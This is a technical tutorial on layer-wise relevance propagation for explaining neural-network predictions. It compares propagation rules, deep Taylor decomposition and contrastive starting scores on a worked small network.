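Adding ε to the denominator can still help, because it weakens the messages from neurons that are barely active. When h1 is 0.05, an ε of 0.1 at that neuron cuts its message to x₁ from 12 to 4, which smooths out the jump. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) reports that networks trained to keep relevance away from image backgrounds converged better with ε than with LRP-0 or gradient × input.

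### Irrelevant features that pass the ReLU

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) propose that noise appears when irrelevant features have positive pre-activations and therefore pass through the ReLUs in the forward pass. They analyze the plain gradient, but their analysis also applies to LRP-0 wherever the input isn't zero.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class, and a network trained on these images was about as accurate as before. Yet its gradient maps were not zero on the patch. The researchers measured how much of each map fell there, and the share was also substantial for gradient × input.

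Their conclusion that such maps can be untruthful doesn't follow. In the measured version of the experiment, every image had the same patch. A constant patch adds a constant amount to each neuron, just as a bias does, so training does little to make the network ignore it. The patch was irrelevant to the task, but it may well have contributed to the score, which is what LRP explains.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether networks filter out the background. For 100 correctly classified images, they switched off values inside the network at the position of either the object or the background, then measured the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit. Switching off object values had the larger effect. But when they looked at the layers' outputs, the network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features. This second observation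 is the core of the hypothesis, but it rests on visual inspection, and they left measuring it to future work.

Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, filters the gradient more strictly during the backward pass. It multiplies each neuron's post-activation by the gradient reaching it and blocks the gradient if the product falls below a threshold. At the top hidden layer of a ReLU network, this product is the neuron's LRP-0 relevance. In the small network, the products are 2, 4 and 0, so a threshold of 3 blocks the gradient at h1 and lets it through at h2. The map becomes (2, 2). This removes the large opposing messages, but the map now adds up to 4 instead of 6, so relevance is no longer conserved.

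On a large ImageNet classifier, Kim and colleagues set the threshold at the 98th percentile of each layer and got maps with almost no background noise. They also saw noise build up in the plain gradient as it passed down the layers, which is consistent with the growth that cancelling contributions cause.

To test whether the maps ranked pixels well, they removed pixels from the CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network. Lower scores are better in both tests:

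| Ranking | Removing the most important pixels | Removing the least important pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |

Rectified Gradient was clearly better at identifying unimportant pixels. It was only slightly better at identifying the most important ones than gradient × input, which came second among the eight methods tested. A noisy-looking map can therefore rank the most important pixels about as well as a much cleaner one.

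### Averaging over noisy inputs

Another remedy is to keep the same rule and average several maps. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced this for gradients, adding random noise to copies of the image and averaging the resulting maps. *SmoothLRP* (Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, 2021) did the same with LRP, using 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. This takes about 50 times as much computation as a single map.

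Averaging the maps from noisy copies of the input smooths the jumps. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.2 in the small network, h1 is active in about half of the copies, so the average is close to (8, −3.6), halfway between the two maps. Averaging does much less to reduce cancelling contributions. At the original input, h1 stays active in nearly every copy, so the average stays close to (14, −8).

The published results are consistent with a modest benefit from averaging. On a photograph of a castle, Raulf and colleagues saw "minor improvements" for every LRP rule they tried. They then compared maps for 300 ImageNet photographs, using a combination of rules, and found that averaging reduced background noise in almost all of them. However, the six participants in a survey tended to prefer the original map when it showed more edges and detail, which averaging often blurs. Raulf and colleagues call their results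 preliminary. More recently, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) examined the range of the averaged scores and how they converge.

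## Choosing a rule for sharing relevance

Under LRP-0, the neuron h1 in the small network turns a relevance of 2 into messages of 12 and −10. The other propagation rules change how relevance is divided, but not the forward pass or the starting relevance. The table compares the rules for the step from the hidden layer to the inputs. The output step uses LRP-0 throughout, so the hidden neurons again have relevances of 2, 4 and 0. Each pair gives the amount for x₁, then for x₂. Neuron h3 has no relevance, so it sends nothing under any of these rules.

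| Rule | Messages from h1 | Messages from h2 | Input scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (12, −10) | (2, 2) | (14, −8) | 6 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (6, −5) | (1.6, 1.6) | (7.6, −3.4) | 4.2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (3.43, −1.43) | (2, 2) | (5.43, 0.57) | 6 |
| z+ | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | 6 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1, with fallback to z+ | (4, −2) | (2, 2) | (6, 0) | 6 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1, without fallback | (4, −2) | (4, 4) | (8, 2) | 10 |
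| Bounded-pixel, range 0 to 3 | (0.75, 1.25) | (2, 2) | (2.75, 3.25) | 6 |
| Squared-weight | (0.53, 1.47) | (0.8, 3.2) | (1.33, 4.67) | 6 |
| Flat | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | 6 |

The network and the input are the same in every row, yet the score of x₂ ranges from −8 to 4.67.

In the formulas below, a superscript plus keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and a superscript minus does the opposite. The terms z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions to neuron j, which are 6 and −5 at h1. A bias counts as one more contribution and keeps its share of the relevance.

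### LRP-epsilon

LRP-ε adds a small number to the size of the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

A neuron with a positive pre-activation loses the fraction ε / (z_j + ε) of its relevance. With ε = 1, h1 loses half of its relevance and h2 loses a fifth, so 1.8 of the 6 units of relevance do not reach the inputs. Both messages from h1 shrink by the same factor, so positive and negative contributions keep their signs and proportions.

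A very small ε only prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.01, the small network gives (13.88, −7.91), and the map of a deep network looks as speckled as under LRP-0. Kohlbrenner and colleagues left LRP-ε out of their comparison because its results were identical to those of LRP-0. If ε is too large, the map fades to a few spots that feed strongly active neurons, and its sum falls well below the score. Whether ε is too large depends on the layer, since an ε of 1 hardly matters where pre-activations are in the hundreds. Anyone who uses an ε with a noticeable effect should report how much relevance it absorbed.

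Nyiri and Gibaru omit the sign from the formula and print a plain +ε, as do Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) in *Relative Attributing Propagation*. The omission is harmless for active ReLU neurons, because their pre-activations are positive. But explaining a logit of −1 with ε = 1 makes the denominator zero.

### LRP-gamma and the z+ rule

LRP-γ conserves relevance and reduces the cancellation itself, by giving extra weight to positive connections:

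R_i = Σ_j a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺) · R_j

At h1, γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution from 6 to 12 and leaves the negative one at −5. The denominator rises from 1 to 7, and the messages shrink to 3.43 and −1.43. Increasing γ moves the result gradually from LRP-0 towards z+:

| γ | Message h1 to x₁ | Message h1 to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 12 | −10 |
| 0.25 | 6 | −4 |
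| 1 | 3.43 | −1.43 |
| 10 | 2.16 | −0.16 |
| no limit (z+) | 2 | 0 |

Unlike LRP-0, the rule also limits how far an active neuron can amplify its relevance. The denominator is larger than γ times the sum of the positive contributions, so the positive messages add up to less than (1 + γ)/γ times the neuron's relevance. This factor is 5 for γ = 0.25, which Nyiri and Gibaru used in their tests, and 2 for γ = 1.

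Nyiri and Gibaru describe LRP-γ as the usual choice for lower layers, because these are closest to the map people look at and noise there is most visible. Too small a γ leaves the speckle in place, but raising it too far removes the evidence against the class. The formula also assumes that the lower neurons have no negative values. With γ = 1, a value of −2 and a weight of 3 would contribute −12 instead of −6, so the rule would strengthen a negative contribution instead of a positive one.

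The z+ rule leaves negative contributions out altogether:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺) · R_j

An active ReLU neuron always receives at least one positive contribution, counting positive biases, so the rule conserves relevance in a ReLU network. If the starting score is positive, no pixel gets negative relevance. No message can exceed the relevance of the neuron it comes from, which makes the maps smooth.

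But a z+ map can't show evidence against the class. In the small network, x₂ gets a score of 2, although the output would fall if x₂ rose slightly. A z+ map of a photograph is typically red all over the recognizable objects, including those of other classes, and it barely changes when a different class is chosen. The rule suits the middle layers of an image network, where smoothness matters most, better than the layers that distinguish between classes. Its other names include LRP-αβ with α = 1 and excitation backprop.

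### LRP-alpha-beta

Bach and colleagues' 2015 rule splits positive and negative contributions separately and then combines the two results:

R_i = Σ_j (α z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Some papers put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1. The pair α = 2, β = 1 then becomes α = 2, β = −1, which is the same rule. Copying β = 1 from a paper that uses a minus sign into code that uses a plus sign would make every negative contribution count in favour.

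LRP-0 makes the same kind of split, but each neuron's contributions determine its weights. At h1, the positive contributions are six times the pre-activation and the negative ones five times, so LRP-0 is equivalent to using α = 6 and β = 5. At h2, which has no negative contributions, it is equivalent to using α = 1 and β = 0. LRP-αβ instead uses one fixed pair for the whole layer, so h1 sends 4 and −2 rather than 12 and −10.

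The fixed pair conserves relevance only at neurons that have both positive and negative contributions. h2 has no negative contributions to receive the share of −β, so a program that drops this term sends out α × 4 = 8 instead of 4, and the input relevances add up to 10. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the literature leaves this requirement implicit. In their example, a neuron with a relevance of 12 sends 24 to the layer below, and the input relevances add up to 18 for a score of 6. They solve this by using z+ at neurons without negative contributions, which gives (6, 0) on the small network. Software can differ in how it handles these neurons, and checking the total relevance at each layer shows which version a program uses.

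Fixed weights also ignore the size of the negative contributions. If the weight from x₂ to h1 were −0.05 instead of −5, h1 would have a pre-activation of 5.95 and a relevance of 11.9. LRP-0 would send −0.1 to x₂, in proportion to its contribution. LRP-αβ would send −11.9, because x₂ is the only negative contributor and gets the entire negative share. With a weight of exactly zero, the fallback would apply and x₂ would get nothing from h1. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the rule can jump in this way when a neuron receives its first negative contribution. Most neurons in an image network have many contributions of each sign, so such extreme cases are less likely.

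Nam and colleagues describe this failure on photographs. When they propagated only the positive shares through VGG-16, and then only the negative ones, both maps highlighted the same parts of the object. Combining them with α = 2 and β = 1 cancelled most of the relevance and left red and blue pixels side by side wherever one sign was slightly stronger. In the table, x₂ scores 0 because of the same cancellation, between −2 through h1 and +2 through h2.

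Relative attributing propagation first ranks neurons by the size of their contributions, regardless of sign. It then subtracts the same amount from every active neuron in a layer, which keeps the total unchanged and makes the weakest neurons negative. The resulting maps separate objects from background more clearly, but a blue pixel now means that the pixel had little influence, not that it counted as evidence against the class.

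### Rules for the input layer

Pixels need separate treatment because, unlike ReLU activations, they can be negative after preprocessing. Also, a black pixel with the value zero would get no relevance under the rules above, even if its darkness mattered.

The bounded-pixel rule, also known as the zB or Zβ rule, uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l_i and h_i:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k w_kj⁺ − h_k w_kj⁻) · R_j

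A connection with a positive weight counts in proportion to how far the pixel's value is above its minimum, and one with a negative weight in proportion to how far the value is below its maximum. If x₁ and x₂ can range from 0 to 3, then at h1, x₁ counts as 2 × 3 = 6 and x₂ as 2 × 5 = 10, so they get 0.75 and 1.25 of the relevance of 2. x₂ gets a positive share even though it suppresses h1, because it could have suppressed h1 more. Positive relevance under this rule therefore means that a pixel contributed more to the neuron's input than the lowest amount it could have.

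The rule conserves relevance and gives every pixel a share of the same sign as the neuron's relevance, provided that the limits are right for the pixel values the network receives. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour, black becomes a negative number, and limits of 0 and 255 would give some pixels shares with the wrong sign.

The squared-weight rule doesn't look at the pixel values at all:

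R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj²) · R_j

This rule suits inputs without natural limits, and it also conserves relevance. But each neuron divides its relevance in the same way for every input, so the map can emphasize features that are absent from the input. On the small network, the rule gives x₂ more than three times as much relevance as x₁. This differs from the results of LRP-αβ and LRP-γ, although Nyiri and Gibaru write that the rule gives results similar to those of both.

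The flat rule divides each neuron's relevance equally among its n_j inputs:

R_i = Σ_j R_j / n_j

This also conserves relevance. In the first layer of VGG-16, each neuron takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so each of the 27 values gets 1/27 of the neuron's relevance. The map loses any detail smaller than the patch and looks slightly blurred.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues value the flat and bounded-pixel rules because shifting the input values doesn't change their maps. If someone recodes black from 0 to −1 and white from 1 to 0, and adjusts the first layer's biases to keep the network's outputs the same, LRP-0 produces a different map. The flat and squared-weight maps stay the same, and so does the bounded-pixel map if its limits shift too.

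### Different rules at different depths

Early applications used one rule throughout the network. By 2019, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe, many researchers had moved to composite strategies, which use different rules at different depths, but had justified them only by looking at the maps. For VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the standard assignment is:

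| Part of VGG-16 | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, next to the output | LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a small ε | Keep what distinguishes the classes |
| Upper 12 convolutional layers | LRP-αβ with α = 1 or 2 | Stop cancelling contributions from growing |
| First convolutional layer, next to the pixels | Flat or bounded-pixel | Handle pixel values properly |

The fully connected layers keep the signed contributions because these separate one class from another. A feature such as a pointed ear may count for "tiger cat" and against "Bernese mountain dog", and a rule that keeps only positive contributions loses the evidence against the dog. LRP-αβ also assumes positive values, while a logit can be negative. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested both approaches on a photograph of the two animals. The maps for the two classes highlighted the same areas when LRP-αβ was used throughout,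 whereas with the composite strategy each map focused on the animal of its class.

In the convolutional layers, the main problem is the amplification that makes LRP-0 maps noisy in deep networks. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute it to shattered gradients, which change abruptly between nearby inputs. They also say that treating positive and negative contributions separately suits convolutional filters because ReLUs come before and after them. In their measurements, the composite approach did better than any single rule, and switching to it mattered more than choosing between α = 1 and α = 2.

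Another common assignment uses LRP-γ in the lower layers and LRP-ε or LRP-γ in the higher ones. Its advantage is that γ can decrease gradually from input to output, so the rule doesn't change abruptly between two layers.

The flat rule can also cover more than the first layer, which changes the scale of the map. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show that using it in the first three convolutional layers merges small details into larger parts, and that using it in all 13 leaves only a rough location. The layers that use it must run upward from the input without gaps, because the rule also gives relevance to inactive neurons. If the output of the small network used the flat rule, h3 would receive 2 even though it contributed nothing. LRP-0 in the layer below would then send 2.67 from h3 to x₁, the input that switched h3 off.

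### Relative LRP

A composite strategy leaves several settings to the user, and Nyiri and Gibaru object that these have to be adjusted for each dataset. Their Relative LRP (2025) has no settings and doesn't divide by the pre-activation. In a fully connected layer, the message from j to i is

z_ij R_j / n_j

where n_j is again the number of inputs to neuron j. For the hidden layer of the small network, x₁ gets (6 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 2 = 10 and x₂ gets (−5 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 2 = −1. These add up to 9 instead of 6. Only their proportions matter, so one can rescale them to 6.67 and −0.67.

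Unlike in LRP-0, each neuron passes on its relevance multiplied by its pre-activation. h2 has twice the relevance of h1 and four times the pre-activation, so it now passes on eight times as much. Neurons whose incoming contributions nearly cancel lose influence, which makes the map less noisy. A very large ε in LRP-ε has nearly the same effect, because it makes the denominators of all neurons almost equal. With ε = 1,000, the input scores are in a ratio of almost exactly 10 to −1.

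Nyiri and Gibaru say the method satisfies conservation up to a factor. This is a weak property, because any set of scores with a non-zero sum can be multiplied by a factor that makes the scores add up to the output. The factor can be negative. If two neurons have pre-activations of 1 and 4 without biases, and relevances of 3 and −1, their relevance adds up to 2. The messages they send add up to 3 − 4 = −1 before the division by n_j, so making them add up to 2 would require a factor of −2, which would reverse every sign.

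The method also needs a correction for residual networks, in which a shortcut carries a layer's input past some layers and adds it to their output. The two branches can have different scales, which produced visible artefacts in the maps. The correction rescales each branch so that its total relevance is the same at both ends, but this again requires dividing by a number that may be small.

Relative LRP is most useful for ranking pixels within one image. It can't show how much of the score a pixel accounts for, and its raw values aren't comparable between images, because the factor depends on the image.

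### Deep Taylor decomposition

LRP's propagation rules began as reasonable ways to divide relevance among neurons. In 2017, Montavon and others proposed deep Taylor decomposition to derive several of these rules from a mathematical principle. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) still cites deep Taylor decomposition as the mathematical justification of LRP.

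It builds on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by its value and its slopes there:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x̃)

If x̃ is a root point, meaning f(x̃) = 0, the score is approximately a sum with one term per feature. Each term can then serve as that feature's relevance.

Samek and colleagues explain why this works poorly for a whole network. An image has many possible root points, and most of them don't resemble real images, so the network may behave erratically there. For a ReLU network without biases, one can always use a nearly black version of the image as the root point, which gives the gradient × input scores. But a nearly black image is far from the original photograph, and they attribute spurious negative scores to this distance. Some functions also can't be split into a separate term for each feature. For f(x, y) = x · y,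 both slopes are zero at the origin, so the expansion there assigns no relevance to either feature.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids expanding the whole network by expanding one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance of neuron j as a constant times its post-activation and looks for a root point in the layer below. For h1, the relevance is 2 · max(0, 3x₁ − 5x₂), which reaches zero wherever 3x₁ = 5x₂. Its slopes on the active side are 6 and −10. Each way of moving from the actual input (2, 1) to such a point gives a different propagation rule:

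| Way to reach zero | Root point | Terms for x₁ and x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both inputs to zero | (0, 0) | 12, −10 | LRP-0 |
| Shrink both, x₁ twice as fast in proportion | (1.43, 0.86) | 3.43, −1.43 | LRP-γ, γ = 1 |
| Lower only the input with a positive weight | (1.67, 1) | 2, 0 | z+ |
| Move towards the worst values, 0 and 3 | (1.88, 1.13) | 0.75, 1.25 | Bounded-pixel |
| Take the shortest path | (1.91, 1.15) | 0.53, 1.47 | Squared-weight |

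LRP-ε also fits the scheme, but the relevance has not reached zero at its reference point. With ε = 1, the reference point is (1, 0.5), where h1 still has a relevance of 1. The rule absorbs this remaining relevance at h1.

As the table shows, the z+ rule compares h1 with a case where x₁ is just too weak to activate it, while LRP-0 compares it with a case where there is no input. The case used by the z+ rule is much closer to the network's actual input.

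But the derivation allows too many splits. For a neuron like h1, with two inputs that both affect it and no bias, any two messages that add up to 2 correspond to some root point. Even the absurd split of 100 and −98 has one, at (−14.67, −8.8). Requiring root points to be close to the input and within its permitted range excludes such cases, but it doesn't single out a good rule. The misleading split by absolute size, 1.09 and 0.91, has a root point of (1.82, 1.09), which is closer to the input than the root point for z+.

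Another problem is that neurons in the same layer use different root points. Under z+, the root point is (1.67, 1) for h1 and (0, 0) for h2. The finished map therefore doesn't compare the image with any single alternative image.

The assumption of a constant factor is also doubtful in deeper networks. In the small network, the z+ rule gives x₁ a relevance of 4, which is its value times a factor of 2. If x₂ fell to 0.9, this factor would rise to 2.5. If x₁ were itself a hidden neuron, the next expansion would hold the factor fixed even though it depends on the layer below. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the change comes from the share of a neuron's positive contributions that its negative ones don't cancel. This share, which is 1/6 for h1, is part of the factor and changes with the input even where the network is exactly linear. Under LRP-0, the factor is the gradient, which is constant there.

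Finally, a root point may not exist. If h2 had a bias of 1 and its inputs couldn't be negative, its pre-activation would always be at least 1. Trained networks have many neurons with positive biases, so a derivation that requires a root point at every neuron can't cover all of them exactly.

Deep Taylor decomposition therefore explains what comparison a rule makes, but it doesn't show that the rule is correct.

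### Each rule as the flow that matches a reference

Gibaru and Nyiri offer a different foundation that doesn't need root points. They assign a number, called a reference, to every connection with a non-zero contribution. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among its incoming connections in proportion to their references. For LRP-0, the references are the signed contributions. For the z+ rule, they are the positive contributions, with zero for the rest.

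They then consider every way of sending relevance through the network that starts from the chosen score and conserves relevance at each neuron. They compare each such flow with the reference using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another, which is zero only when the two match. They prove that, as long as none of the totals is zero, exactly one conserving flow has a relative entropy of zero, and it is the propagation rule belonging to the reference.

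Negative references require an extra condition, because relative entropy compares only the proportions of absolute values. At h1, the LRP-0 messages of 12 and −10 have the same absolute proportions as 1.09 and 0.91. Requiring the signs to follow the pattern of the reference leaves only 12 and −10.

Once the score and the fractions at every neuron are fixed, one can calculate all the messages from the top down, so their uniqueness is not very surprising. The more useful result is that conservation becomes an explicit requirement, which shows where LRP-αβ violates it.

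It also suggests new rules. Gibaru and Nyiri let α and β vary between neurons, in a rule they call LRPN-αβ. This family includes z+, LRP-αβ with the fallback and, with the weights described earlier, LRP-0. They also propose setting α_j to the neuron's value divided by the largest value in its layer, so that more active neurons send more of their relevance to their positive contributions. They take this idea from Hebb's principle that connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger.

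In the small network, this gives h1 an α of 1/4, so a quarter of h1's relevance goes to its positive contributions and the rest goes to its negative ones, with a positive sign. x₁ then gets 0.5 from h1 and x₂ gets 1.5. h2 has no negative contributions, so it sends 2 to each input, and the final scores are (2.5, 3.5). x₂ suppressed h1 but gets most of h1's relevance, and the map shows x₂ as evidence in favour. The rule did well in one of the researchers' faithfulness tests, but its colours don't show which way a pixel pushed the score.

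Another new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, compares the flow along each connection with the reference, rather than the fractions at each neuron. Suppose an input of 1 feeds two hidden neurons with weights of 1, and these feed the output with weights of 4 and 1. The z+ rule divides the score of 5 into 4 and 1 based only on the last layer, while the Sinkhorn rule uses both layers and sends 3.33 through the first neuron and 1.67 through the second.

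This balance has a drawback. Multiplying the first neuron's value by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 doesn't change the function the network computes, but the Sinkhorn rule now sends 4.29 through that neuron, while the z+ result stays at 4. The Sinkhorn calculation also requires repeated passes, which took 22 seconds per photograph on VGG-16, compared with 0.16 seconds for z+.

The theorem doesn't show which reference is right, as Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge, and it doesn't guarantee that the resulting map is faithful. It also applies when the reference is the absolute size of each contribution, and the unique conserving flow is then the misleading split of 1.09 and 0.91.

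The framework of Xiong and colleagues has the same limit. They divide a total relevance of 1 among all the paths through a network, where each path includes one neuron from each layer. They calculate the relevance of any group of neurons by adding up the relevance of the paths that pass through it. Under LRP-0, the four active paths in the small network have relevance 2, −1.67, 0.33 and 0.33. Under z+, they have 0.33, 0, 0.33 and 0.33. Both sets add up to 1, and both are valid under the framework.

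## Where to use values before or after the activation function

Each neuron has two values that a propagation rule can use, its pre-activation z_j and its post-activation a_j. The choice between them arises at four points in the procedure, though papers often discuss it as a single choice, and standard LRP uses different values at different points.

| Point in the procedure | What standard LRP uses |
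|---|---|
| Starting relevance of the explained class | The logit, before the softmax |
| Value a lower neuron sends, inside z_ij | The post-activation a_i |
| Denominator that turns contributions into fractions | The pre-activation z_j |
| Relevance of an inactive neuron | Zero, because its post-activation is zero |

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use both kinds of value together in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. The relevance R_j belongs to a_j, but they split it by z_ij / z_j, and z_ij contains a_i. They also call z_ij a pre-activation, so here too the subscripts are a safer guide than the name.

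### The starting score

LRP is linear in its starting relevance, so scaling the starting relevance scales the whole map by the same factor, and starting from two classes at once gives the sum of their separate maps. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* therefore represents the starting relevance as a list of weights, one for each output.

We can see what this means for the softmax by adding a second class, B, to the small network, with output weights of 1, 1 and 0 from h1, h2 and h3. Its logit is 1 + 4 = 5. The original class, A, has a logit of 6, so the softmax gives A a probability of 0.731.

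Starting class A's relevance at its probability, 0.731, instead of its logit, 6, multiplies the whole map by 0.12, but the map looks the same once the software adjusts the colour scale. If the logit is negative, the same swap reverses every colour. For a class with a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.1, the factor is −0.05, so evidence against the class turns red.

The scale of the starting value does matter when someone adds up relevance maps from many inputs. Becking and colleagues added up maps this way to find which of a network's weights they could store less precisely. Starting from the class score instead of 1 gives confident predictions more influence on the total, which they consider sensible because a low score usually means low confidence.

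The map changes only if relevance starts on more than one class. The table compares five ways to assign the starting relevance in the small network, using the z+ rule for the step down to the inputs.

| Start | A | B | Relevance of h1, h2 | Relevance of x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 0 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Probability | 0.731 | 0 | 0.24, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.24 |
| Difference between the logits | 6 | −5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
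| Equal and opposite | 6 | −6 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.4, −0.4 |
| Softmax gradient | 0.197 | −0.197 | 0.026, −0.026 | 0.013, −0.013 |

The last three starts are contrastive, meaning they explain why the network prefers A to B rather than what makes up the score for A. They are useful because ordinary maps for different classes can look alike. On the small network, the z+ map is (4, 2) for A and (3, 2) for B. Gu, Yang and Tresp, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found the same similarity on photographs with three well-known image networks. The maps for the top three classes were almost identical to one another and to a map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred.

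They explain this by noting that the same neurons are active, and so receive relevance, whichever class is explained. They conclude that LRP maps can't depend on the class. But those neurons can receive different amounts of relevance for different classes. If the weight from h1 to B were −1 instead of 1, relevance would still pass through h1 and h2 for both classes, yet the LRP-0 map would be (14, −8) for A and (−4, 7) for B.

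The rule probably did more to cause their result, since they used z+ in every layer above the first, and z+ produces maps that barely change with the class. The two remedies are a composite strategy with a signed rule near the output and a contrastive start.

Gu and colleagues' contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and another for its opposite, subtracts the second from the first and replaces negative results with zero. In one version, the opposite is all the other classes, which share the chosen class's score equally. With only two classes, this is the equal-and-opposite start in the table. In the other version, the opposite is the chosen class with all its output weights negated. This works only with a rule that treats positive and negative contributions differently, such as z+. Under LRP-0 without biases, negating all the weights leaves every fraction z_ij / z_j unchanged,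 so the two maps would be identical and their difference would be zero everywhere.

In photographs of zebras and elephants, both contrastive versions marked only the animal in question. Their measured gains over ordinary LRP varied by network. Gu and colleagues covered a small patch at the highest point of each map and recorded how far the activation for the correct class fell. On AlexNet, an older image network, the drop rose from 0.162 with ordinary LRP to 0.209 and 0.203 with the two contrastive versions. On VGG-16, it rose only from 0.371 to 0.384 and 0.391. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps hardly depend on the class, reached 0.448 on VGG-16, so this test is a weak measure of how well a method tells classes apart.

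An equal split also wastes most of the penalty on classes that have nothing to do with the image. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, instead start from the derivative of the chosen class's probability p_t with respect to each logit:

- p_t (1 − p_t) for the chosen class
- −p_t p_n for every other class n

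Suppose that, out of 1,000 classes, "zebra" has a probability of 0.6 and "elephant" 0.3. The equal split gives "elephant" 1/999 of the penalty, while the softmax gradient gives it 0.3/0.4, or three quarters. In the pictures that Iwana and colleagues show, the softmax gradient removed competing objects more cleanly, such as the spider from a map for "spider web". It did badly when the target object filled the whole image. It also did badly when the target was a minor part of the image, because the competing classes overwhelmed it.

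Both of these starts make the total relevance zero, which distorts the relevance of evidence that the classes share. In the small network, h2 adds 4 to each logit. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so h2 has no effect on the preference for A. Both starts still give h2 negative relevance, because 4 is a larger fraction of B's logit than of A's. Starting from the difference between the logits, with 6 for A and −5 for B, gives h2 zero relevance, and the map adds up to 1, which is A's lead over B.

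The same dependence on differences is an argument against explaining the plain logit. If the weights from h2 to both classes rose by 1, the logits would become 10 and 9 and the probabilities would stay the same. The ordinary z+ map for A would change from (4, 2) to (6, 4), while the difference map would stay at (1, 0). Part of any logit map can therefore describe something that doesn't affect the decision.

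To study wrong answers in language models, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) starts LRP from the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a plausible alternative, which removes the computation common to both. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) starts from a single logit and acknowledges that this misses some components that suppress an answer. The plain logit is still the right starting point for explaining a score, for instance in a regression model, where there is no alternative to subtract. The label on a contrastive map needs to name both the class and the alternative.

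### The value a lower neuron sends

Inside the network, the contribution z_ij has to use the post-activation a_i, because that is the value the upper neuron received. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) traces the meaning of the finished map to the fact that its terms come from the weighted activations of the sending neurons.

Suppose a program uses the hidden neurons' pre-activations, 1, 4 and −3, at the output of the small network. The contributions become 2, 4 and −9, which add up to −3. Dividing by −3 and multiplying by the score of 6 gives the hidden neurons these relevances:

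(2/−3 × 6, 4/−3 × 6, −9/−3 × 6) = (−4, −8, 18)

The step down to the inputs then proceeds correctly:

| From | Relevance | Message to x₁ | Message to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −4 | −24 | 20 |
| h2 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| h3 | 18 | 24 | −6 |
| Total | 6 | −4 | 10 |

The relevance adds up to 6 in every layer, so the program passes the conservation check. But the neuron whose output was zero received three times the total score, and the signs in the map are the reverse of those in the correct map, (14, −8).

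Without its ReLUs, the small network would compute x₁ − 5x₂, which is 2 − 5 = −3 for this input. The map shows the contributions from that ReLU-free network, 2 and −5, multiplied by −2 so that they add up to 6. Conservation only shows that the relevance values add up to the right total, not that they reflect the computation that produced it.

The mistake is easier to catch when it affects only the numerators. If the program uses the pre-activations there but the true output of 6 in the denominator, the hidden relevances are 2, 4 and −9, which add up to −3 instead of 6. Comparing the map with gradient × input would reveal the mistake in either case.

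### The denominator

The denominator has to be z_j, the value of neuron j before the activation function. The contributions to j and its bias add up to z_j, so dividing each of them by z_j gives fractions that add up to 1. If a program divides by a_j, the value after the activation function, the fractions add up to z_j / a_j, and the relevance that j passes down is multiplied by that factor.

An active ReLU neuron has the same value before and after the activation function, so the choice makes no difference. If the neuron is inactive, dividing by a_j gives 0/0, which the usual small constant in the denominator turns into zero. Some descriptions of LRP can therefore refer loosely to a neuron's "output" in the denominator without causing trouble. Nyiri and Gibaru, for example, say the problem of small denominators arises when contributions are large and outputs are close to zero.

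With other activation functions, the values differ. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid into the range from 0 to 1. GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU, lets small negative values through.

| Function and pre-activation | a_j | Slope at z_j | a_j / z_j | z_j / a_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU at 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh at 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.482 | 2.07 |
| GELU at −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | 0.159 | 6.30 |
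| Sigmoid at 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.25 | 50.25 | 0.02 |
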